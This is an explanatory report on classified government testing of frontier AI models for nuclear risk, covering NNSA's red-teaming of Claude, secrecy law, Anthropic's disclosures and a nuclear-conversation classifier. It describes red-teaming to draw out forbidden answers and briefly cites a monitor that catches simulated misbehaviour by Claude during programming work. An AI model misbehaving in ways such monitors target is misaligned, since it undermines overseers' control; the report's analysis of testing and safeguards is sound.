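# What the public learns from classified government tests of frontier AI models

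## What classified testing is and why its results are hard to publish

Classified testing is the secret part of governments' safety testing of advanced AI. Officials check whether a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, has knowledge or skills that could help someone build a nuclear weapon, attack protected computer systems or do other serious harm. The questions, methods or results are secret by law, and only people with security clearances may see them. The developer and the government decide what to tell the public, within the limits of the law.

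Typically, the developer hands over a copy of its model, and engineers install it on a computer network that the government has approved for secret material. Experts with clearances then question the model. In red-teaming, they try to draw out harmful or forbidden answers. In automated testing, a program puts a fixed list of questions to one model after another. The experts grade the answers against what they know, and because some of that knowledge is secret, the developer may never see the answer key. In the best-known case, US nuclear specialists began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a top secret environment in April 2024, and Anthropic did not disclose the findings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

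### Who does the testing, and on whose orders

Those specialists work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works against nuclear proliferation. They run the nuclear tests of AI models because they have lawful access to weapons knowledge that an ordinary AI company does not.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests AI models and is AI companies' main point of contact with the government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence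 (CAISSI).

CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, where agencies share experts and equipment, red-team models and develop tests together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

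NIST set up the taskforce in November 2024 to carry out the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, which President Biden had signed four weeks earlier. It divided the testing of AI models between agencies. The Commerce Department would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for most dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk. Alongside this work, the NSA would be responsible for classified tests for cyberattacks, and NNSA for classified tests for nuclear and radiological dangers.

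NNSA had 120 days to seek the ability to test models quickly and systematically, in facilities that could handle nuclear secrets and classified information about threats. It had to write automated tests and keep them up to date, build an interface for human red-teaming, and work out the technical and legal means of moving a company's model into the facility securely. It had to complete its first evaluations of a model within 30 days of receiving it. Testers had to try the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after extra training or other changes that might make it more capable.

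Biden also required the Energy Department to report to the President in writing at least once a year. Each report had to include a concise summary of the department's findings on each model, a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting, and a statement on whether the testing methods were adequate. None of these provisions called for a public version.

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls the old memorandum "outdated". The public text of the new memorandum does not direct NNSA to test AI models. Its closest provision directs several officials, including the Secretary of Energy, to help willing companies secure their technology, possibly through joint red-team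 exercises. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could give NNSA a testing task. Three days before signing the memorandum, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he ordered classified benchmarking of AI models, but only of their cyber abilities.

The rescission of NSM-25 does not show that nuclear testing has stopped. NNSA started testing Claude six months before Biden signed the memorandum, so it evidently did not need the memorandum to begin. A month before the rescission, NIST announced CAISI's newest agreements with developers in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These agreements provide for testing in classified environments. The rescission did remove the public statement of what NNSA has to test, how fast, and what it must report to the President.

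### Restricted Data and other secrets

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets separate rules for nuclear secrets. It creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Restricted Data is secret from the start until an official decides to release it, whereas most other secrets are classified only after an official decides they need protection.

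Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces this idea to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, where all atomic-energy information was "born classified". The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* explains that the Act is commonly read to apply the same rule to information that no government agency helped create. The government has relied on that reading in court only once, to stop a publication, and the case did not settle whether the reading is correct.

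The Energy Department applies the Act less sweepingly than "born classified" suggests. Under its regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification rules on it. The director considers, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help a terrorist group or another state develop a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from it. If significant doubt remains, the director cannot classify it. When private persons in the United States generate information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can declare it Restricted Data. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the declaration in the Federal Register, though it need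 not reveal any details.

The distinction between private and government information matters for AI testing. If a company's staff, without security clearances, question a model about nuclear weapons in their own office, they generate private information, which stays unclassified under the regulation unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary intervenes. If NNSA puts the same questions to the same model on a government network, the answers appear to be government information, which the regulation defines as anything that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. If so, any answer about weapons design is presumed secret as soon as the model produces it. This is an inference, because the 2018 regulation was not written with chatbots in mind, but it is difficult to see how a test at NNSA could fall outside the definition.

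The regulation also forbids officials to classify information to hide an error, spare an organisation embarrassment or restrain competition. So they can't classify a test result merely because it reflects badly on a company's model.

Officials classify most other national security secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy, Guidance & Reports* shows that the department runs the two systems side by side. Under the executive order, officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless items if together they reveal a connection that no single item does. A list of test questions is an obvious candidate, because each question might come from an ordinary textbook while the whole list might show which gaps in an attacker's knowledge the government most fears a model could fill.

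### The "no comment" policy

Books, news articles and websites sometimes contain classified nuclear information, either because it was leaked or because an outsider worked it out, and a model that has learned from such text can repeat it. Under the Energy Department's regulation, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify the information. People with access to Restricted Data who come across it in the open literature must not confirm or expand on its classification status or technical accuracy.

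The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate the classified information, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. The sanctions for intentional violations range from administrative measures to criminal penalties. Training slides that the Department of Energy (2014) issued with the bulletin show how broad the definition is. A cleared employee may read a web page that has a secret in its third paragraph and may send a colleague the link, but adding a note to check out paragraph three is a comment. So is putting the page into a collection made up only of open documents that contain secrets. Disparaging the information can also count as a comment, and the slides list saying that a published weapon design was a joke among the forbidden remarks.

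Neither document mentions AI, but a public grade on a model's answer comes very close to meeting the definition. If a cleared expert announces whether the answer was right, an uncleared reader can either confirm a piece of nuclear information or rule it out. Even a statement that a particular model had given out Restricted Data could count, because it would help people locate the information, at least while they could still use the model.

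The slides also show how a "no comment" can reveal a secret. If an official says there are no nuclear weapons in country X or country Y, but answers "no comment" about country Z, listeners can infer that Z has them. The department therefore advises staff to decline all questions of that type in the same words each time. Applied to AI, this advice would discourage NNSA from publishing good results for nine models and keeping quiet about a tenth. Under this policy, silence about every model is safer, so outsiders can't infer anything about a particular model from the silence.

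The policy does allow cleared employees on official duty to speak about a classified subject when they know that the specific information is unclassified, and the department can make exceptions for safety, public health "or other concerns". It binds only people who have access, so a developer's uncleared researchers can publish any grades they choose. If they obtain clearances to work with NNSA, they become better informed but lose some of that freedom.

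### How a score can give away an answer

A total score does not always avoid these problems, even though it doesn't show how any particular answer was graded. An invented example shows why.

Two models, A and B, take the same test of ten questions, each worth one point. The questions and both models' answers have become public. The answers are identical except on one question, where A answered "red" and B answered "blue". The government keeps the grade for each question secret and publishes only the totals, 7 for A and 8 for B.

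The nine shared answers earned both models the same number of points, so the one-point difference between their totals can only have come from the tenth question. B's answer, "blue", is therefore right, and A's answer, "red", is wrong. The outsider also learns that exactly seven of the nine shared answers are right. If the totals had been equal, and each question has a single right answer, both "red" and "blue" would have to be wrong.

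This works only if the outsider knows the questions and the answers each model gave in the test itself, the graders marked both models against the same key, and the totals are exact. The models' answers are hard to know because a model can answer the same question differently on different days, and because testers often work with a version that the public cannot use. If the models had differed on two questions and the totals were still one point apart, the outsider would know that B got one of the two right and that both models got the other wrong, but not which was which. With totals from more models that took the same test, the outsider may be able to tell.

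An agency can block the calculation at the first step by keeping its questions secret, or at the last step by reporting score ranges instead of exact scores. "Both models scored between 5 and 9" is true whether the right answer is "red" or "blue", so it doesn't reveal which is right. The agency has to choose the ranges with some care, because a boundary between 7 and 8 would undo the protection. If the pass mark were 8, "A failed and B passed" would reveal as much as the exact scores did.

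The Energy Department already reports some nuclear facts as ranges. Under its regulation, officials generally presume that the yields of specific weapons are Restricted Data, but they presume that the yield range of a US nuclear test, such as "20-150 kilotons", is unclassified. However, a reader who knows only that a model scored between 5 and 9 cannot tell whether its successor, in the same range, is much more dangerous.

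### What a reviewable report contains

An outsider can check the conclusion of a safety evaluation only if the published account answers five questions.

1. Which version of the model did the testers examine, and with which safeguards? NIST says that developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. A result for such a version is about what the model knows. A result for the version on sale is about what a customer can get out of it. Neither can stand in for the other.
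2. What was the method? The reader needs to know how many questions there were, whether people or programs asked them, how long the red-teaming lasted and who did the grading.
3. What was the threshold? Many developers name capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. "No serious concern" means little unless the testers had settled beforehand what a serious concern would be.
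4. What was the result, and how uncertain is it? A score from one run of ten questions deserves much less confidence than the same score over hundreds of questions and several runs. It also matters how often the graders disagreed.
5. What decision followed? The developer might have released the model unchanged, added a safeguard, delayed the release or done nothing at all.

Biden ordered a yearly assessment from the Energy Department that would have answered several of these questions for the President. It would have included findings for each model, a recommendation on corrective action and an evaluation of the methods.

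Classification law affects the five questions very unevenly. It most restricts answers to the fourth, and to the parts of the second that would expose the test questions or the answer key. The name of a model version, the state of its safeguards and the decision to release it are not, on their face, data about the design of a weapon. If a public account omits them, the Restricted Data rules are a weak explanation, and commercial confidentiality or caution may be a better one.

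Testers can also keep questions secret while publishing the scores. The company Scale AI, working with CAISI, built a 600-question chemistry test called DualChem and keeps its data out of public circulation so that developers cannot train their models on it. According to FedScoop, Scale has still reported that the roughly 30 frontier models it tested were generally about 50% accurate and that the best reached roughly 67%. Chemistry has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so NNSA could not simply copy this approach.

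### Displacement and supplement

Secret testing can affect public evidence in two main ways. It can displace public evidence, meaning that evidence developers or agencies used to publish, or would have published, no longer appears because the testing is now secret. It can also supplement public evidence, meaning that it adds knowledge or safeguards while the public evidence continues as before.

In a clear case of displacement, a developer would first publish its own nuclear tests in its system cards, the reports that developers release with new models on their abilities, risks and safety tests. It would include the number of questions, the scores and the threshold. After a classified programme began, the developer would replace all of these details in the next card with a statement that the government had tested the model. In a clear case of supplement, the next card would still include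 the scores, along with something new, perhaps a government finding in broad terms or a safeguard that outside researchers could try.

Real cases are likely to be less clear. A developer may drop a test because every new model gets full marks on it, or because a competitor publishes less, and an agency may stop reporting because its leadership or budget has changed. If public evidence shrinks just after a classified programme starts, the timing suggests a link but does not prove that the programme was the cause. A stated reason would be better evidence, and so would a comparison with a danger that has no classified programme. If a developer starts publishing less about its chemistry tests in the same months as its nuclear tests, nuclear secrecy probably did not cause the change.

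Displacement is hardest to judge when nothing was public before or after the classified testing. In that case, the testing can only have displaced results that someone would otherwise have published. An outsider has to look for indirect signs of this, such as an earlier promise to publish or the nuclear results of a rival developer that has no classified partner.

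## What Anthropic has said about the nuclear tests of Claude

Most of what the public knows about NNSA's tests of Claude comes from short statements Anthropic has made since November 2024. That month, the company told Axios that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April. The tests were part of a pilot programme that was due to run through February 2025 and also gave NNSA access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Axios does not mention Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model in the spring of 2024.

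Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. The company believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. It withheld the findings from the public but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of its partnership with NNSA. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May, dates a formal partnership to February 2024. In a post on its website that August, Anthropic wrote that it had partnered with NNSA "last April". This must mean April 2024, because the post also describes a completed year of red-teaming. Perhaps the two sides signed an agreement in February and began testing in April, once the model was running on a secure network.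 The difference matters little for safety, but it shows that the public has only the company's loose summaries to rely on, even for basic facts.

In the August post, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations after the pilot, and that the two had begun to develop safeguards together, including a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and benign. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, later told WIRED that NNSA had been red-teaming "successive Claude models" in its own secure cloud and giving Anthropic feedback. Her remarks, as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, do not name the models.

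### The nuclear paragraph in the Claude 4 system card

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is more than 120 pages long and has one five-sentence paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. That paragraph deserves a close reading because it is a formal statement in the document Anthropic uses to justify releasing a model.

In the first sentence, Anthropic says it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. It gives no reason. Classification law is not an obvious one, because tests by a company's own uncleared staff are normally unclassified. The reason may be the one Anthropic gives in the paragraph just above for running no specific chemical evaluations, which is that it was prioritizing biology. For chemical weapons, it relied on analysis by the British and American AI safety institutes. Anthropic had therefore left three of the four weapons categories to governments,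 including chemical weapons, to which nuclear secrecy does not apply.

The second sentence dates the partnership and describes its purpose, which is for NNSA to evaluate "our AI models", but Anthropic does not name the models. A reader therefore can't tell whether NNSA had tested Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 by the time Anthropic released them, or had tested only their predecessors. The reader also can't tell whether NNSA received a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. Anthropic used such versions where it could in its own weapons tests, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew.

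Anthropic then says that it does not publish the results, but that they inform "targeted safety measures" it develops with NNSA. Outsiders had to take this on trust when the card came out, but the classifier announced three months later provided some evidence for it. According to Anthropic's August post, NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to draw up a list of warning signs, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company.

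According to the card, NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive nuclear information. This explains why Anthropic doesn't have the full results, but the card doesn't explain why the company keeps the metrics private. If NNSA shares them with employees who lack clearances, they should not be classified, although an agency can also restrict how a recipient shares unclassified information. Anthropic may have promised NNSA to keep the metrics private, the two may worry that a series of scores would let someone work out the answers, or Anthropic may simply prefer not to publish them.

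In the last sentence, Anthropic presents the partnership as evidence of its commitment to "rigorous third-party testing". The testing may well be rigorous, since NNSA has the right experts and had been at work for a year. But readers can't judge this from the paragraph, which doesn't include the number of questions, the hours of red-teaming, or any thresholds, results or decisions that followed from them. The same card includes thresholds and scores for many biology tests.

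The card is incomplete even for biology. Anthropic writes that some thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are too sensitive to publish, and that it shares its complete assessment with its outside testing partners instead. This gives at least a few outsiders the chance to disagree, but not about the nuclear results, because Anthropic can't share what NNSA has not given it.

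### Applying a threshold to results the company cannot see

NNSA's testers have the questions, Claude's answers, the grades and the secret knowledge behind the grades. Anthropic has only the high-level metrics, the guidance and the list of warning signs, and the public knows only that testing took place. What Anthropic doesn't know may matter more for safety than what the public doesn't know, because Anthropic decides whether to release the model and with which safeguards. People who worry about secrecy usually focus on what is kept from the public.

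In May 2025 Anthropic made that decision using capability thresholds. If a model crossed one, the company would move it from its baseline safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), to a stricter set, ASL-3. The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the October 2024 wording of the relevant threshold, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. That help is measured against what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

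The company had an internal procedure for checking such judgements. Its Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote a report, a second team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision. The second team could ask to see the questions or challenge the grading in a biological test. It could do neither in a nuclear test, so it would have to accept NNSA's figures or disregard them.

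How much this mattered depends on the decision. As ordinarily read, the threshold covers all four kinds of weapon, and serious help with any one of them is enough to cross it. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because, after biological tests, the company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Those results alone were reason enough for the precaution, whatever NNSA had found.

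Claude Sonnet 4 is a harder case. To keep it under ASL-2, Anthropic needed grounds for thinking that the model would not give significant help with any of the four kinds of weapon, but the reasons in the card are about biology. There is a similar gap for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic ruled out that it needed the stricter ASL-4 safeguards, which were meant for models that could help state weapons programmes. A state is much more likely than a small group to be able to build a nuclear weapon, yet the tests the card lists for this level are all biological. NNSA's metrics may have supported both decisions, but Anthropic does not say that they did.

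Anthropic could apply a threshold without seeing the underlying results by giving NNSA the definition and asking for a yes or no. People who know the classified answers would then decide, and NNSA would not have to disclose any secrets. But the definition is about uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it, and red-teaming does not measure that directly. If an expert gets a dangerous fact out of Claude, that does not show that a novice could do the same, or that the novice couldn't have found the fact in a library.

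Alternatively, the two sides could agree in advance on a score that would trigger stronger safeguards. This would be easier to run, and Anthropic could compare each model with the previous one. Anthropic would still have to trust that the test was hard enough and covered the parts of weapons work where a model could help most.

A third approach is to argue from general knowledge, without the results, that AI is unlikely to make the decisive difference. Anthropic does not disclose in the system card whether it used any of these approaches, but in February 2026 it published an argument of the third kind.

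### How nuclear risk left the voluntary thresholds

The thresholds belong to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. An earlier version set a single threshold for all CBRN weapons. In Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, the thresholds still cover chemical and biological weapons, now divided into known and novel ones, but no longer cover nuclear and radiological weapons.

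The policy does not explain the change, as Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. They suggested that the company might have come to think a nuclear or radiological catastrophe unlikely. Anthropic's (2026) announcement doesn't mention nuclear weapons. It describes the ASL-3 deployment standard, which had formally covered all four categories, as "primarily" about chemical and biological weapons.

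Anthropic did give a reason in its *Risk Report* (2026), the first of a new series of documents, which the announcement links to. A footnote there explains why the company now writes "CB" rather than "CBRN". Anthropic argues that knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more than that of nuclear and radiological weapons, which are limited more by access to materials. The company says it is focusing on chemical and biological weapons "for the time being" and is working closely with the Energy Department to make sure that it models nuclear risks adequately.

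The argument is strong for the small groups that the lower threshold was meant to cover, because a group without plutonium or highly enriched uranium can't build a nuclear weapon, however good its advice. It is weaker for a state with money and engineers, which may already have the material or may lack only the know-how to produce it. Congress considered that know-how sensitive enough to include in the definition of Restricted Data. Anthropic had added a threshold for state programmes less than a year before, but the footnote does not discuss those programmes separately.

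The footnote also cites no test result. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, has offered a different reason for doubting that Claude is much of a nuclear danger. Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier to guard them is unnecessary. NNSA can test that premise by checking whether Claude has picked up secrets from leaked documents or pieced together something sensitive from open ones. Anthropic's argument about materials would hold to some extent whatever NNSA found, so the company could have dropped the threshold after reassuring results, after worrying ones, or without giving the results much weight.

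The public evidence suggests that the decision was ordinary prioritisation, although the secrecy of the tests may have contributed. A threshold is awkward to operate when the company can't see the evidence, especially in a policy built around published reports. In an appendix to the *Risk Report*, Anthropic sets out its criteria for choosing risks, which include the likely damage and a clear role for AI beyond that of other technologies. Nuclear weapons do poorly on the second criterion because they are limited mainly by materials. Williams and Freund also note that the same revision removed references to cyber operations from the policy, although these had never been a formal category. Anthropic had also been focusing more on biology well before the revision. It later wrote that when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, biological weapons were a major initial focus of both its evaluations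 and its safeguards.

Whatever the cause, the change also reduces what the public can learn. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report and try to justify it briefly, and it permits redactions for national security reasons. If nuclear weapons were still among the thresholds, Anthropic would have to cover them in each report, and readers would see a chapter with some passages removed and an explanation. Where the policy calls for an outside reviewer, that reviewer would also comment on whether the redactions were reasonable. Because Anthropic no longer has to include a nuclear chapter, it can leave the subject out without having to disclose or explain a redaction.

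Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, but its list of changes does not mention restoring nuclear risk. The closest provision is the threshold for AI that could automate research in sensitive fields, which gives "weapons development" as an example. For now, though, Anthropic evaluates only whether its models can automate AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*) lists autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons as the risks in the August 2026 report, but not nuclear risk. The system card of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes chemical and biological weapons in its contents list and risk summary but has no nuclear section.

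Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework does cover nuclear risk. The company published it shortly before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act came into force on 1 January 2026, to meet the law's requirements. According to Anthropic, the framework describes how it assesses and mitigates all four CBRN threats and sets tiers for evaluating its models' capabilities in each. Within two months, Anthropic had included nuclear weapons in this legal compliance document and removed them from the document it describes as its view of best practice.

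| Date | Document | Treatment of nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* | Part of a single CBRN threshold |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | One paragraph on NNSA, no results |
| Before January 2026 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Covered, according to the company's announcement |
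| February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, as described by Williams and Freund | Removed without explanation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, first Risk Report | One footnote, giving access to materials as the reason |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No threshold |
| August 2026 | Risk Report, as described by thezvi | Not among the risks listed |
| September 2026 | System card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | No nuclear section in the contents list or risk summary |

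### The federal ban

On 27 February 2026, three days after Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*, Associated Press). The dispute was about military use. Anthropic refused to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk".

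The order reached NNSA through the Energy Department. An NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Trump had given agencies six months to phase out the technology, a period that would have ended at the end of August. The spokesperson's statement, as Salem quotes it, does not mention the nuclear tests.

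It is unclear whether the order should have applied to the tests. An agency testing Claude for dangerous knowledge doesn't depend on it the way an agency drafting documents with it does, and a government that distrusts a company has more reason to examine its product. But the order was broad, and NNSA can't test Claude without running it on a government network, probably under some kind of agreement with Anthropic. The partnership also had a second purpose that looks much more like ordinary use. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described it as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.

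According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had led a thaw in relations by June 2026, before a new clash with the administration took Anthropic's models offline. None of these reports establishes whether NNSA suspended its tests, ended them or continued them throughout. Anthropic's statement that it was working closely with the Energy Department dates from just before the ban, so it is not evidence of what happened afterwards.

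If the tests did stop, readers of Anthropic's system cards would have had no way to notice. The company had never published a score from the tests, and by September its newest card had no nuclear section. In May 2025 Anthropic was running no nuclear evaluations of its own. Unless it has started since, an end to NNSA's work would mean that nobody was testing new Claude models for nuclear risk in this way.

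### Other developers

In the August 2025 post, Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, so that any developer could build similar safeguards with NNSA. The offer covered the method for building a classifier but not the results of the tests on Claude.

Other companies also have the government contacts that such testing would require. Axios reported that OpenAI signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, the same month as Anthropic, to have its models tested for national security risks before release. Shortly after the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would deploy models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Salem. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a wider federal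 push for frontier AI companies to work with the Energy Department's national laboratories, including those that developed the atomic bomb.

The Pentagon wants to use OpenAI's models, and the laboratory partnerships are mainly meant to speed up scientific research. Only the agreement with the AI Safety Institute is about testing, and Axios does not report whether it covered nuclear weapons. In none of the three cases did a company disclose the agency, the danger and at least some of the models, as Anthropic did. NNSA may still have tested other developers' models. Anthropic did not publicly mention the pilot during its first seven months, and another developer could have been through the same process without announcing it.

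## The nuclear classifier and the numbers released about it

Anthropic has published test results for one product of its work with NNSA, a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations with Claude into concerning and benign. When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it reported that in a preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

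The scores look excellent, but they come from a small test that Anthropic largely wrote itself, and they measure the filter, not Claude.

### How Anthropic and NNSA built it

Anthropic's account of the work, which also involved the Energy Department's national laboratories, has five steps.

1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a shareable list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
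2. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations in real time.
3. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, meaning prompts written for the test and not taken from users. Some were harmful and some benign, and Anthropic knew which label each one should get.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
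5. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

Anthropic calls exchanging information the hardest part, harder than the engineering. Testing the filter on real conversations would have meant showing users' private chats to NNSA, a nuclear weapons agency. NNSA could have offered questions from its own red-teaming, but Anthropic's engineers could not have read them if they were classified. Synthetic prompts allowed testing without Anthropic sharing user data or NNSA sharing anything it wasn't free to share. A company spokesperson also gave privacy as the reason for using synthetic prompts in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

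Labeling a question also reveals less than grading an answer, because a grade can confirm a piece of nuclear information. If a cleared expert marks a question as concerning, an uncleared reader learns only that the government worries about the topic. That may be why NNSA could go through hundreds of labels with Anthropic but gave it only high-level metrics from the red-teaming. A complete list of worrying topics is still sensitive. Marina Favaro of Anthropic told WIRED that the list is controlled but not classified, so that the company's technical staff and other developers can use it.

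The classifier and its test have the same origin, so if someone asks about weapons in a way that neither NNSA nor Anthropic thought of, the classifier may miss it and the test won't reveal the gap. Anthropic also doesn't disclose whether the published scores come from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. Classifiers usually do better on examples already used to correct them. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, and if these were the same prompts, the scores are too high.

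### Working backwards from the scores

Anthropic did not publish the exact number of prompts, or how many were harmful and how many were benign. FedScoop reported that there were more than 300 in total. That figure and the three scores are enough to work out most of the missing numbers.

Because the classifier raised no false alarms, all its errors were harmful prompts that it labelled as benign. These misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts (100% minus 94.8%) and 3.8% of all the prompts (100% minus 96.2%). If H is the number of harmful prompts and N is the total, then

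0.052 × H = 0.038 × N, so H / N = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of the test prompts were therefore harmful.

The number of misses also has to be a whole number. Eleven misses would give an accuracy of 96.2% only if the test had between 286 and 293 prompts, too few to match FedScoop's figure. Twelve misses would give that accuracy with between 312 and 319 prompts. The smallest test that fits all the published figures therefore had 12 misses among roughly 230 harmful and 85 benign prompts. Slightly larger tests with 13 or 14 misses also fit.

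However, FedScoop's figure is for the prompts Anthropic developed, and the company may have used only some of them in the test it reported. The three percentages would also fit a much smaller test, with 3 misses among 58 harmful prompts and no errors on 21 benign ones.

Even 85 benign prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.5% of benign conversations would still have about a 5% chance (0.965^85) of labelling all 85 correctly. A perfect result on 85 prompts is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. With only 21 benign prompts, the limit would be about 13%.

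The detection rate is uncertain too. If the classifier missed 12 of 230 harmful prompts, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. All these margins account only for chance in the choice of prompts. They apply to real use only if the synthetic prompts resemble what real users write, which is a big assumption.

Anthropic has published sample sizes for other safeguards. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* describes a monitor that watches for misbehaviour by Claude when Anthropic's staff use it for programming. The monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one test and 98% of 46 in another. The number of prompts in the nuclear test seems unlikely to reveal anything about weapons, so classification is a poor explanation for leaving it out.

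### Accuracy and false alarms

FedScoop and Axios prominently reported that the classifier was 96% accurate, but accuracy is the least informative of the three scores because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would have been 73% accurate in this test. In real use, where nearly all conversations are benign, one that flagged nothing would be almost 100% accurate.

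The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. A miss could let someone get help with a weapon, whereas a false alarm might waste a reviewer's time or interrupt a student's coursework. The two errors are easy to mix up. Axios first reported that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, and later corrected the story to say it had labelled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

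False alarms matter most when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are harmful. At the published detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. How useful its flags are would then depend almost entirely on the share of benign conversations it also flags.

| Benign conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Harmful conversations caught | Share of flags that are harmful | Error-free benign prompts needed to support the rate |
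|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 35,000 | 95 | 0.3% | 85 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% | 30,000 |

The last column shows how many benign prompts the classifier would have to label without error for an outsider to conclude, at 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is no higher than the rate in the first column.

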